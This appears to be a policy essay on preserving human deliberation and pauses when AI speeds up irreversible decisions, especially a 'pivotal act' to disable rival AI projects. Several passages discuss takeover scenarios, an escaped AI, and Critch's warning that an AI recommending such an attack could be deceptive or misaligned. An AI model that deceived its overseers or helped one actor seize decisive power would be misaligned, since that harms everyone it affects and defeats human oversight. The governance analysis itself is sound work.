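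This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can see inside the model, but a weaker one to the loss of human records. The tribunal had graves and survivors, whereas an inquiry into a decision to go to war mostly has the papers and memories of those who took part. If three weeks of drafts, objections and meetings shrink to an hour with an AI, there are fewer papers and witnesses to corroborate anything. Secrecy would make this worse. The United States gave the tribunal satellite images on condition that nobody discuss in court how it had obtained them, and a government or an AI company could protect a model in the same way.

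A complete log could make up for part of the loss by preserving the leader's exact questions, which minutes usually omit. The Cove proposes that the record of each AI-assisted strike name the model and include its confidence score, the evidence officers checked and any doubts about the training data. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* also calls for records of what operators, commanders and legal advisers decided, in a form that outsiders can review.

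*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the consequences. The Iraq Inquiry could question the Attorney General about why his advice on the legality of the war changed within a week. If an AI's answer changes from "unlawful" at nine o'clock to "lawful" at ten, the cause may be chance or a reworded question. The log would contain both answers, but only the leader could explain why the government acted on the later one.

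## AI companies and governments deciding whether to use a decisive AI capability

Nobody has publicly reported a company or government deciding whether to use a decisive AI capability. The evidence therefore consists of arguments about whether anyone should plan to use one, documents on who approves risky steps, and smaller decisions. The closest of these smaller decisions became public in December 2026, when two AI companies disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in widely used encryption.

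### From a working capability to an attack

Suppose an AI company finds that its newest model could wreck every rival's data centres. The company has to decide whether to attack, hand the capability to its government, or do neither. The table gives invented times for each step.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming that the capability works | 10 | 2 | Finding out what the rivals' networks are really like |
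| Drawing up options | 6 | Under an hour | Very little |
| Legal opinion | 5 | 1 | A lawyer reading the draft and agreeing to sign it |
| Board or cabinet | 2 | 2 | Members reading, objecting and voting |
| Notice to government or allies | 5 | 5 | Their leaders meeting and answering |
| Execution | Under an hour | Under an hour | Very little |
| Total | 28 | 10 | |

AI saves the most time on the first three steps. It can run thousands of trial attacks overnight on a copy of a rival's network, although the copy may differ from the real network in ways that only an attack would reveal. It can also draft the legal opinion in minutes. A private company's opinion would probably be short, because breaking into other people's computers is a crime in most countries. The lawyer's main question would therefore be whether a government could authorise it.

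The board and the allies still take seven days, because AI can brief each director and translate the papers for each ally but can't agree on their behalf. Those seven days were a quarter of the total without AI and are 70% of it with AI, so anyone who wants to go faster will look at those steps first.

When AI speeds up the company's internal work, waiting for allies is also more likely to delay the decision. Suppose the company called its allies on the first morning and they took eight days to answer. Without AI, the staff and the board would need 23 days anyway, so waiting for the allies would add nothing. With AI, the staff and the board would finish in about five days, so waiting would add three. If a rival is close, someone will point out the risk of waiting those three days.

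Another reason notice is the easiest step to drop is that anyone who hears of a surprise attack might reveal it. A company could use the 18 days that AI saves to consult more people, but only if its leaders want to hear from them.

### Critch's case against planning to act alone

The argument for a pivotal act has two premises. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might cause human extinction if its developers are not extremely careful. The second is that if the first careful developer lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe system. Some people conclude that the first developer should use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

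In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts both premises, with a small change to the second, but rejects the conclusion. He argues that a developer does not have to do everything itself. Well before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to "neutral-but-influential outsiders" who had doubted such capabilities were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

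Critch also thinks planning an attack does harm years before anyone carries it out. The developer has to recruit people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and as the team grows, its members begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. When staff leave, other companies learn of the plan and start to fear for their property and even their physical safety. Frightened companies then take more risks to develop the capability first.

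Critch supports developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but objects to AI developers planning to build them. The disagreement is therefore largely about who decides. Outsiders have time to object to a plan that needs their help, because nothing happens until they agree, but if a developer can carry out the plan alone, the developer chooses how much time they get.

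In 2022, Critch wrote that his impression from conversations was that successful AI companies did not hold the pivotal act philosophy. That impression is now more than four years old.

### Yudkowsky's case that slower routes will fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about extinction risk from AI, doubts that the collective route can work. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes his central claim that "There are no pivotal weak acts." He argues that stopping every other developer takes a great deal of power, and that anything that powerful is dangerous. Milder steps, such as using AI to improve public debate, might be worthwhile, but a less careful company could still destroy the world six months later, or an open-source group a year later.

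Critch agrees that a single act would have to be powerful to work, but he draws the opposite conclusion. If any act that powerful is also unsafe, that is a reason not to entrust it to a single actor.

In a comment on the same post, Yudkowsky asked who would run Critch's worldwide system for shutting down rogue AI, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence its operators would use against countries that refused. On this view, the collective route sounds gentler only because nobody has described it in detail. Other sceptics pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it in 2022, although its risks were well known.

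One commenter on Critch's earlier post called whether institutions can be persuaded "the biggest crux", and this seems right. A developer has little excuse for acting alone if governments would act on good evidence within months. Otherwise, a person who expects extinction might accept all the harms Critch lists, even though his list is still accurate.

Another reply questioned both sides' premise that the first careful developer must stop everyone else. It suggested that a leading project with safe AI could develop vaccines and other defences, deter attackers and help rivals to reach agreements. If a developer asks an AI how to shut down the other projects, the AI might never list these options.

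### How fast advice affects both arguments

Fast AI advice weakens the claim that institutions are too slow, but only to the extent that analysis causes the delay. Suppose an agreement between several states to limit AI development would take a year, with four months for drafting and designing inspections and eight for persuading governments to accept it. An AI that did the drafting and design in a day would still leave eight months, which is longer than the six in Yudkowsky's example. The outcome would change only if AI also shortened the persuading, perhaps by making inspections so reliable that governments had less to argue about.

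Yudkowsky's reasoning rests on more than slowness. In the passage that *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes, he says the problem is unsolved partly because some powerful actors do not want anyone to solve it, and better papers will not necessarily change their minds.

However, AI also removes some of the practical obstacles to acting alone, including several that Critch's case relied on. A developer in 2022 would have needed a large team for the engineering, intelligence, planning and legal work, and Critch expected such a team to be hard to recruit and harder to hold together. If AI does most of this work, a handful of executives may be enough. They would quarrel less among themselves, and fewer people could stop them.

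If each person who knows of the plan has a 2% chance of warning someone outside, independently of the others, there is a 55% chance that at least one of 40 people will do so. With five people, the chance falls to about 10%. The real figures would differ because colleagues influence one another, but by reducing the staff needed, AI still leaves fewer people who might object, as well as less time for them to do so.

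Critch's concern about fear is probably stronger when an attack takes less time to prepare. If a rival knows that a company needs a month to prepare an attack, it can hope to notice the preparations. If the company can go from idea to attack in a day, the rival has to worry all the time. When a close rival is frightened, neither side can safely pause for as long.

Critch warns that an AI that recommends such an attack could be deceptive or misaligned in ways its developers do not understand. Destroying every other AI project would also remove the models people could have used to check that AI. A second opinion from another developer's model would be most valuable just before the attack, but it is also the opinion a secretive team is least likely to ask for.

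### Better advice and fewer obstacles

Some writers think too little AI advice is the greater danger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can do research could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. People would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, without being able to think any faster.

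They illustrate this by imagining history sped up tenfold. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Human thought would not speed up along with everything else, so they also imagine technology advancing at its usual pace while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, which would leave less time to deliberate even if every institution kept its usual schedule.

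Their remedy includes building AI tools now for forecasting, negotiation and advice, and removing unnecessary bureaucratic obstacles to governments using them. Otherwise, a government with slow procurement could face these decisions with worse advice than the companies it is supposed to oversee. A minister without AI may spend the whole three weeks trying to understand what the rival has built. This is a serious objection to keeping AI out of government in order to protect deliberation.

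Rules that delay the use of AI tools are different from rules that delay acting on their advice. Making a ministry wait a year for access to a forecasting system doesn't protect anyone from a hasty attack, but requiring a second minister to approve the attack might. Reformers can remove the first kind of rule and keep the second if they can tell them apart. This may be difficult in practice, because the same office often handles both and people can complain that both are red tape.

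MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect AI advice to solve the problem of speed, because human brains and institutional schedules will still limit good decisions. They add that leaders may find it harder to judge between conflicting advice from AI systems, even when much of it is sound. They also want to spread computing centres and access to advanced AI across democratic countries, so that no single group can use a temporary lead to take control. This would make it less likely that anyone has a decisive capability and must decide whether to use it.

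MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a technology that could make an attack less tempting. Two countries might agree to build verifiable limits into their automated armed forces, so that neither had to fear a sudden strike. They add that such commitments could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. Signing one would then be irreversible too, so a government that had an AI negotiate the text overnight would have the same reason to wait before accepting it.

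Qureshi (2025) makes a similar case in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Qureshi is especially hopeful about tools that would let one party check whether another is building a dangerous weapon without exposing everything else to surveillance. This might be the most useful tool for the company in the example, because it would show whether the rival was really two months away, which the company can't learn by rereading the existing reports.

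Qureshi answers the objection that people will use such tools to do harm by arguing that truly malicious actors are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding. This is only partly reassuring about pivotal acts, because most people who advocate them believe they would be saving the world, and they could still do harm. Better advice could correct a team's mistaken belief about a rival's progress, but it could also give a sincere but mistaken team the means to succeed. Qureshi accepts that the tools could, in extreme cases, help someone seize power, and recommends giving many institutions access to them.

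### Who has to approve

The most recent commitment by the leading American companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

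That committee would be a natural place for a human check on a pivotal act, but the accord only asks it to oversee the controls on a model, not to approve what the company does with the model. The four layers do not include a waiting period, and a system could pass them all because it reliably does what its owners want. Its owners could then order it to attack a rival. To address hacking, the accord asks companies to prevent models from accessing systems "in unintended ways", but an attack that the chief executive ordered would be intended.

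The accord is also voluntary. Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Under the companies' own safety frameworks that applied in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board before going ahead. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and a board committee could review the decision. Google DeepMind left approval to an internal governance body. These frameworks covered training, protecting and releasing models. None set a minimum time between a recommendation and an irreversible step, and none was written for a decision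 to disable a competitor.

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the final decision belonged to executives who would also feel pressure from competitors. A director who learns of a decision before it takes effect can object, but how much time they have depends on how early they learn of it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers must report most incidents within 15 days of learning about them under SB 53, and within 72 hours under the RAISE Act. Neither law requires a developer to wait a minimum period before acting, or specifies who must approve a particular use.

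SB 53 covers models that a company uses internally, which matters because a company could use a decisive capability without releasing it. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that went from discovering a capability to attacking with it in ten days could finish almost twelve weeks before its next summary was due.

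None of these documents regulates pivotal acts. That is understandable, because they were written mostly to address accidents, criminals and models that escape control, and ordinary criminal law already forbids sabotage. But criminal law does much less to restrain a government, or a company acting with a government's permission. In those cases, whether there is a pause before acting would depend on that government's own procedures.

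### Shorter testing before release

Releasing a model is a smaller decision than attacking a rival, but it has some of the same features. Competitors create pressure to hurry, AI can do part of the checking, and a company cannot fully undo a release if people have already used the model to cause harm.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automated tests can cover in a day what once took people weeks, but they mostly check for dangers people have already thought of. Outside testers may need time to think of new ones.

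According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a draft executive order in May 2026 proposed giving the US government 90 days to examine powerful AI models before release. Trump was due to sign it in late May but held back after the industry objected. The order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that he signed it less than two weeks after the postponed ceremony.

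*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) explains that the framework lets companies submit their models up to 30 days before release. The 30 days are a maximum, not a mandatory pause, so a company could submit its model two days before release, or not at all, and still comply. The review also depends on a planned public release, and a company or government that meant to use a model secretly would not announce one.

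Companies sometimes hold back by choice. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company still planned to release the model widely soon, but would at first limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. A staged release keeps part of the decision open because the company can delay the next stage if the testers find a problem, although it can't take back what they have already learned.

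### The cryptography disclosure

Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected, and the companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

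In this real case, two private companies found something that could help an attacker, knew that others might find it too, and had to decide what to do. The capability was not decisive, and nobody has suggested that either company considered using it against a competitor.

They chose secrecy, which is easier to reverse than publication because a company can't make people forget a published method. But Anthropic does not withhold everything. In July it decided to publish *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and a new way to attack a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected any system in use, so publishing them put few people at risk.

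Withholding the capability is also risky, because the weaknesses remain until people replace the affected systems. The joint statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs", and two companies had already found weaknesses separately. The companies therefore used secrecy to gain time and asked everyone to use that time to replace affected systems. They moved the target for replacing their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. This resembles a pause used for useful work, and suggests that a developer with an offensive discovery can use its lead for defence.

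The disclosure supports part of Critch's argument, because companies showed a surprising capability to influential outsiders, who then acted. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and that eight technology companies backed the call. Yudkowsky could reply that this was an easy case because almost everyone wants secure encryption and the new standards already existed. Stopping AI projects would mean asking governments and companies to give up something they want.

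It also shows that consultation can go badly. On 30 November Anthropic had announced a different finding, a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers said was not practical. Two days later the agency made its urgent call, and on the same day a separate government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo and colleagues write that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. Cryptocurrencies plunged. The coordinated statements of 5 December were partly an attempt to repair the damage, but investors who had sold in a panic could not undo their losses. A warning can have irreversible effects too, and a few more days of coordination before the first warning might have prevented some of them.

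The companies also chose to tell one government first. A government that learns of a weakness early can protect its own networks, but it could also use the weakness to spy on others who have not heard about it. Nothing public suggests that the United States has done so. The companies' statement mentions consulting only the US government, although people all over the world rely on the same cryptography. In Critch's terms, the companies involved an outsider, but a national government competing with other countries is hardly neutral.

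This case is the closest public parallel to a decision about a decisive AI capability, but outsiders cannot tell how long the companies deliberated because the companies have not released the dates. They say they found the weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them promptly, which could mean a gap of hours or weeks. Withholding the dates may be sensible, since a date could help others work out which model made the discovery and how. The companies also have not said who approved the decision, whether anyone argued for another course, or whether AI helped draw up the options.

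## Procedures that keep a pause and a human check

Gun shops, operating theatres, stock exchanges and armies already have rules that make people stop before they do something they can't undo. Researchers have measured the effects of waiting periods and checklists, but most of the evidence for the other rules comes from individual cases. A government that wanted to slow down the first use of a decisive AI capability could borrow from all of these rules.

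### Fixed waiting periods

Most American states have at some time since 1970 made people wait for a handgun after buying it, typically for two to seven days. This is the simplest kind of mandatory pause, because the buyer has nothing to do in the meantime. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) suggest in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* that the wait might save lives because anger and suicidal impulses pass, and the opportunity for violence may be gone by the time the gun arrives. Some people with a short-lived motive may also not bother to buy a gun at all.

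Luca and colleagues compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted waiting periods with changes in other states between 1970 and 2014. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides, or 36 fewer a year in an average state. States might have adopted them when violence was about to fall anyway, so the researchers also studied a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from 1994 to 1998. The estimated reduction was again 17%. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, which suggests people did not switch to other weapons. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, but this result did not hold up when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend.

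A later study, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), found a much smaller effect. It estimated that five years after a waiting period begins, gun homicides are at 0.99 times their expected level, with a 95% range of 0.87 to 1.14. A fall of 17% would be 0.83, which is outside that range. But the study's method assumed that any single gun law was unlikely to change deaths by more than about 20% in either direction, which pulls the estimates towards no effect. The study put the probability that waiting periods reduce gun homicides at 53%, and gun deaths overall at 86%. An enforced delay of a few days may well prevent some deaths, but its effect on homicide is uncertain.

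A waiting period for buying a gun can't stop someone who already owns one, or who still wants to kill after a week. A wait should work better against an impulse than against a settled belief, such as the British government's belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It is also easier to enforce on a gun buyer, because the shop imposes it, than on a head of government, who can usually waive a rule they made themselves.

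Banks fit vaults with time locks that managers cannot open early, even if robbers threaten them. Engineers could build the same kind of delay into the software that launches an attack. A leader could order the engineers to build a way around it, but that would take time and more people would know about it.

### Forced checks before the irreversible step

In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported the results of introducing a 19-item surgical checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Teams had to confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, and check that they had considered several standard precautions. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Hospitals in many countries quickly adopted the checklist, although the study only compared results before and after hospitals began using it and did not assign hospitals at random.

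Ontario then encouraged every hospital to use a checklist, and from July 2010 hospitals had to publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before hospitals introduced checklists with about 106,000 afterward, at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed. Almost all the large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations.

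The Ontario data are compatible with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the original study. *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) gives both sides' explanations. Haynes and Gawande object that the Ontario researchers looked only three months after hospitals adopted the checklist and included many minor procedures, such as eye surgery, in which patients rarely die. These objections are only partly convincing, because the Ontario team got similar results with longer intervals and found no significant fall among patients who stayed in hospital.

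Haynes and Gawande also argue that a checklist works only when hospitals help their staff to use it well. In Scotland, where a national safety programme did this, deaths after surgery fell by 39%, or by 36.6% according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. There was no similar fall among patients who did not have operations. In England, where an early order to use the checklist came without such help, staff filled in the forms but often did not carry out the checks properly. But 97 of the Ontario hospitals had run a training or support programme, so a lack of help can't fully explain the Ontario results. Urbach and Dimick reply that hospitals and teams that complete a programme differ from those that don't, which can make the programme look more effective than it is.

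A completed form is poor evidence that anyone checked the data. A ministry could easily report that officials had ticked "source data verified" before every attack, but it would learn more by recording how many errors the checks found and how often they changed the plan.

### A second person or body that must agree

American missile crews work in pairs so that no single officer can launch. The second officer helps confirm that the order is genuine. Only the president has to decide whether the order is wise, and the second officer has no role in that decision.

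Requiring consent can add time as well as judgement. In August 2013 President Obama was preparing to strike Syria after a sarin attack near Damascus. Britain's House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against supporting military action, and two days later Obama said he would ask Congress for approval. The search for consent delayed the strike by about two weeks. In that time, before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, an alternative nobody had been seriously considering. Syria surrendered its declared stockpile over the following year, though it used sarin again in 2017. Critics argue that the retreat made later American threats less believable.

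An ally's refusal matters most when the attacker needs something from the ally. In 1986 France refused to let American bombers cross its territory from England to Libya. The crews bombed Libya anyway by flying around France and Spain, which added more than a thousand miles each way. Britain had more influence because the bombers used its bases, and Margaret Thatcher asked about the targets and the public justification before agreeing.

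A cyberattack on computing centres might not need another country's bases or airspace, so a government that wanted an ally to have a real veto would have to create one, for example by giving the ally one of two keys that activate the software. Few governments would accept that for their most powerful weapon. Requiring a minister's consent is easier to arrange but is a weaker check, because the leader may have chosen the minister for loyalty and both may have read the same AI summary.

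### Automatic halts

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall sharply. If the S&P 500, the main American share index, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

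Very short halts can matter when machines are reacting to one another. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. An automatic safeguard paused one important futures market for five seconds, and prices there stabilised and began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause was too short for much human deliberation, but it gave buyers a chance to return.

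In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. Many observers think traders had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. A rival that knew a halt was coming might likewise attack before it began, or use the halt to prepare.

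A market also has a price that a computer can track, but no comparable number measures whether the case for an attack is weakening. Some warning signs are still easy to define. A procedure could pause the decision when an intelligence agency withdraws a key report, when a target's file is more than a certain number of days old, or when the rival offers to admit inspectors. The pause would have to be automatic, so that commanders could not bypass it as they reportedly bypassed the warnings at Minab.

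### Conditions settled in advance

A government can decide ahead of a crisis what it would need to know before attacking, so that nobody has to set the standard during one. It can also test and rehearse the attack, as American forces did before the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

Advance planning can also remove choices. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II believed for a few hours that France might stay out of the war, and he wanted to send the whole German army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, replied that this was impossible because the army had prepared to attack in the west and could not improvise another deployment. Some historians doubt that it was impossible, but the Kaiser had no other plan to choose.

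Advance conditions are therefore safer when they limit when a government may act than when they require it to act. Under the rule "No attack unless two independent sources confirm the rival's progress," a government can still decide against attacking after both sources agree, whereas "Attack once the rival is within two months" commits it to attacking.

A leader who could pick whichever AI answer offered a legal justification could get around these conditions in the same way, and vague words such as "credible" and "imminent" would make that easier. A condition is harder to get around if an outsider could check it, for example by finding out whether the second source had only repeated the first.

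### Reversible steps first

Kennedy valued the blockade of Cuba partly because it left other steps open if it failed. A government facing a rival's AI project could likewise protect its own networks, demand inspections, limit the rival's supply of chips, or interrupt one computing centre for an hour to show what it could do. Each step gives the rival a chance to respond and the government some evidence of whether its beliefs were right.

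But small steps can create a need for larger ones. In March 1965 the United States began a bombing campaign against North Vietnam that its planners meant to increase gradually and could stop at any time. The air base at Da Nang needed protection, so marines landed there the same month. The number of American troops in South Vietnam rose from about 23,000 at the end of 1964 to more than 180,000 a year later. The government could have reversed many of the individual steps, but reversing all of them became very hard.

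Demonstrating a cyberweapon may also ruin it. If the rival finds out how the government interrupted one computing centre, the rival can repair the same weakness everywhere else. A government that believes it has only one chance will be reluctant to use it on a warning. Steps that don't reveal the weakness, such as private talks or better defences, avoid this problem.

### Proposals made for AI

Of these six devices, only fixed waits and automatic halts regulate time directly. The others may take time, but people in a hurry can complete them in minutes. Most proposals for AI have the same limitation.

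Sienknecht argues in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* that an AI can't be responsible for a decision, and that so many people contribute to its output that no individual clearly is either. Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body that would let particular people take responsibility on the machine's behalf. According to Sienknecht's brief in Erskine's collection, the body would include experts in law, ethics and technology, along with developers, decision-makers and members of civil society. It would be part of the military, have strong links to the political system, and advise the people deciding whether to use force.

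Such a body could ask questions that a small circle of advisers would miss. But its role is only advisory, and its members could not refuse, so it isn't a human check in the full sense. The brief also doesn't give it a minimum time to answer, so a leader could send it a 200-page AI analysis at noon and order the attack at one o'clock.

In another of these briefs, Yee-Kuang Heng recommends training analysts to understand AI and giving an office the job of challenging AI-assisted intelligence. Heng wants organisations to build the habit of questioning AI outputs before a crisis, which is sensible because people are unlikely to learn it during one. Britain's Ministry of Defence has already tried something similar, though not with AI in mind. After the Iraq Inquiry, it published a handbook, *The Good Operation* (2018), which tells staff that anyone can challenge a plan, and in 2022 it created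 an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge. Heng's brief doesn't, however, set aside the time that trained staff would need to question AI outputs.

Erskine and Jenny Davis describe how an organisation can lose that time by shortening the period for checking a type of prediction, perhaps because past checks found little, until staff regard the checks as redundant or can no longer carry them out. The organisation would still satisfy a rule that only requires a person's approval, because someone would still sign.

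*Governing Acceleration*, a student essay by Anisha Mohammed in Oxford Political Review, addresses time more directly than the other proposals. It calls for deliberate friction, which could include delays for especially risky decisions, compulsory human review when a conflict is about to escalate, and independent teams that test AI recommendations. Mohammed recognizes that leaders would have to accept the strategic and reputational disadvantages of going slower. The essay doesn't specify how long a delay should last, who could waive it or what should happen in an emergency, and the proposal's success would depend on these details.

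Neil Renic makes a related case for keeping some "slack" in decisions about force, comparing a fully optimised decision process to the supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic. Renic also suggests running decision-makers through virtual-reality exercises at different speeds to find the point at which they can no longer reason about a decision or override the machine. A government could use the results to choose the length of a pause.

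Governments have mostly promised that a person will decide. The United States, Britain and France made this commitment about nuclear weapons in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. It is valuable that these governments oppose launches by machine alone. But a president who ordered retaliation within the three to seven minutes available would fully comply with these commitments.

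The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The outline sets no minimum time for any decision, but nobody has negotiated the text yet, so Britain could still propose a minimum.

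| Proposal | Requires a person or body | Sets a minimum time | Includes power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sienknecht's oversight body | Yes | No | No |
| Heng's training and challenge office | Yes | No | No |
| Deliberate friction | Yes | Yes, but no length given | Not specified |
| Commitments on nuclear use | Yes | No | Yes, for the leader |
| Manchester Compact | Yes | Not in the outline | Not specified |

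International rules on military AI have a wider gap. Erskine and Miller see a "conspicuous blind spot" in the discussion of such rules. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) note that two leading frameworks, an American-sponsored political declaration and a blueprint from an international summit process, do not distinguish between AI used during a war and AI used in deciding whether to start one. An officer choosing a target and a head of government deciding whether to start a war need very different amounts of time, so a rule written for both is unlikely to specify how much time either should have.

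### A design for a 72-hour decision

Suppose the government in the example adopts a rule that the head of government and six ministers decide on any attack meant to disable a rival's AI projects. They have 72 hours from the formal request for a decision, which in this case comes at 8 a.m. on Monday.

| Hours | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The AI produces its analysis, legal draft and options | Staff |
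| 1–4 | Ministers write down their own views, read the analysis and hold a first vote | The seven |
| 4–28 | Checking of source data | 20 analysts who did not work on the AI's analysis |
| 4–40 | Preparation of an opposing case | A separate team of six |
| 28–60 | Consultation | The chief lawyer, two allies and leaders of the legislature |
| 60–70 | Reading and sleep, with no meetings | The seven |
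| 70–72 | Second vote | The seven |

Ministers write down their views before reading the analysis because experiments suggest that people otherwise rely too much on the AI's answer. The first vote can only end the matter, or open the review and approve reversible steps such as strengthening the country's own networks; it can't authorise the attack.

The source check begins with a list of the premises the attack depends on. If there are twelve premises, each resting on five documents, and an analyst needs two hours to trace each document to its origin, the work takes 120 analyst-hours. If the plan also covers 40 buildings, and confirming the current use of each takes three hours, that adds another 120 analyst-hours. Twenty analysts can do all of this work in twelve hours each, within a 24-hour window. They mark each premise as confirmed, contradicted or unconfirmed. If a premise is contradicted,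 the clock stops automatically for 24 hours while the staff find out what else depended on it.

Some premises will stay unconfirmed, because an informant may not be reachable within a day. The analysts would have to tell the ministers this plainly. Otherwise, a fluent AI summary could make a guess sound as certain as a confirmed fact.

The opposing team works without seeing the AI's recommendation. It uses a different model and, where possible, different sources, and it has to propose at least one option that isn't on the AI's list. Its task is to argue against the attack, because a team told only to challenge the official view could make the attack look more urgent. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet forces. Team B concluded that the agency had been too complacent, but many of Team B's own estimates later proved too high.

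The government has 32 hours to consult its allies, which is enough for leaders who will take a telephone call but too short for most parliaments to debate a question. All seven ministers receive the allies' answers verbatim. The allies can object, but they can't stop the attack unless the government has given them one of the keys. The chief lawyer can stop it by refusing to sign, and the head of government can't replace the lawyer during the waiting period.

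At the second vote, all seven write down their decisions at the same time, so nobody can wait to see what the head of government prefers. The attack can go ahead only if at least five of them, including the head of government, vote in favour. An approval expires after 24 hours, and analysts must repeat the most important source checks in the six hours before the attack, since facts can change after a vote.

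The checks matter more than the waiting. At the rate assumed in the earlier worked example, three days of waiting alone would expose only about 26% of false premises. If a premise has a 5% chance of being false and the AI catches half of such errors, the chance of an undetected false premise is about 1.9% after the wait. If the source check and the opposing case together catch half of the remaining errors, that chance falls to about 0.9%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why 72 hours of ordinary business followed by a second meeting would achieve little.

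### The emergency exception

The rule doesn't apply to blocking an attack that has already begun. For anything else, one named person can shorten the 72-hour pause. This person should have a named substitute and be someone the head of government can't dismiss, such as the chair of the legislature's intelligence committee. Some constitutions would not allow a legislator to control a military decision this way, and those countries would need another official with similar independence.

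Anyone who wants the exception must state in writing what will happen before the 72 hours are over, the evidence for it, and why no reversible step would deal with it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* distinguishes inherent from induced shortages of time, and the approver can use that distinction. A shortage might be inherent if a rival is about to activate a weapon, and induced if a minister has promised the president an answer by tonight.

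The approver can cut the period to twelve hours but no further. In that time, analysts check the claim of urgency and the most important premise, the opposing team gives a short oral case, and the seven still hold their second vote. They can approve only the smallest action that would remove the immediate danger.

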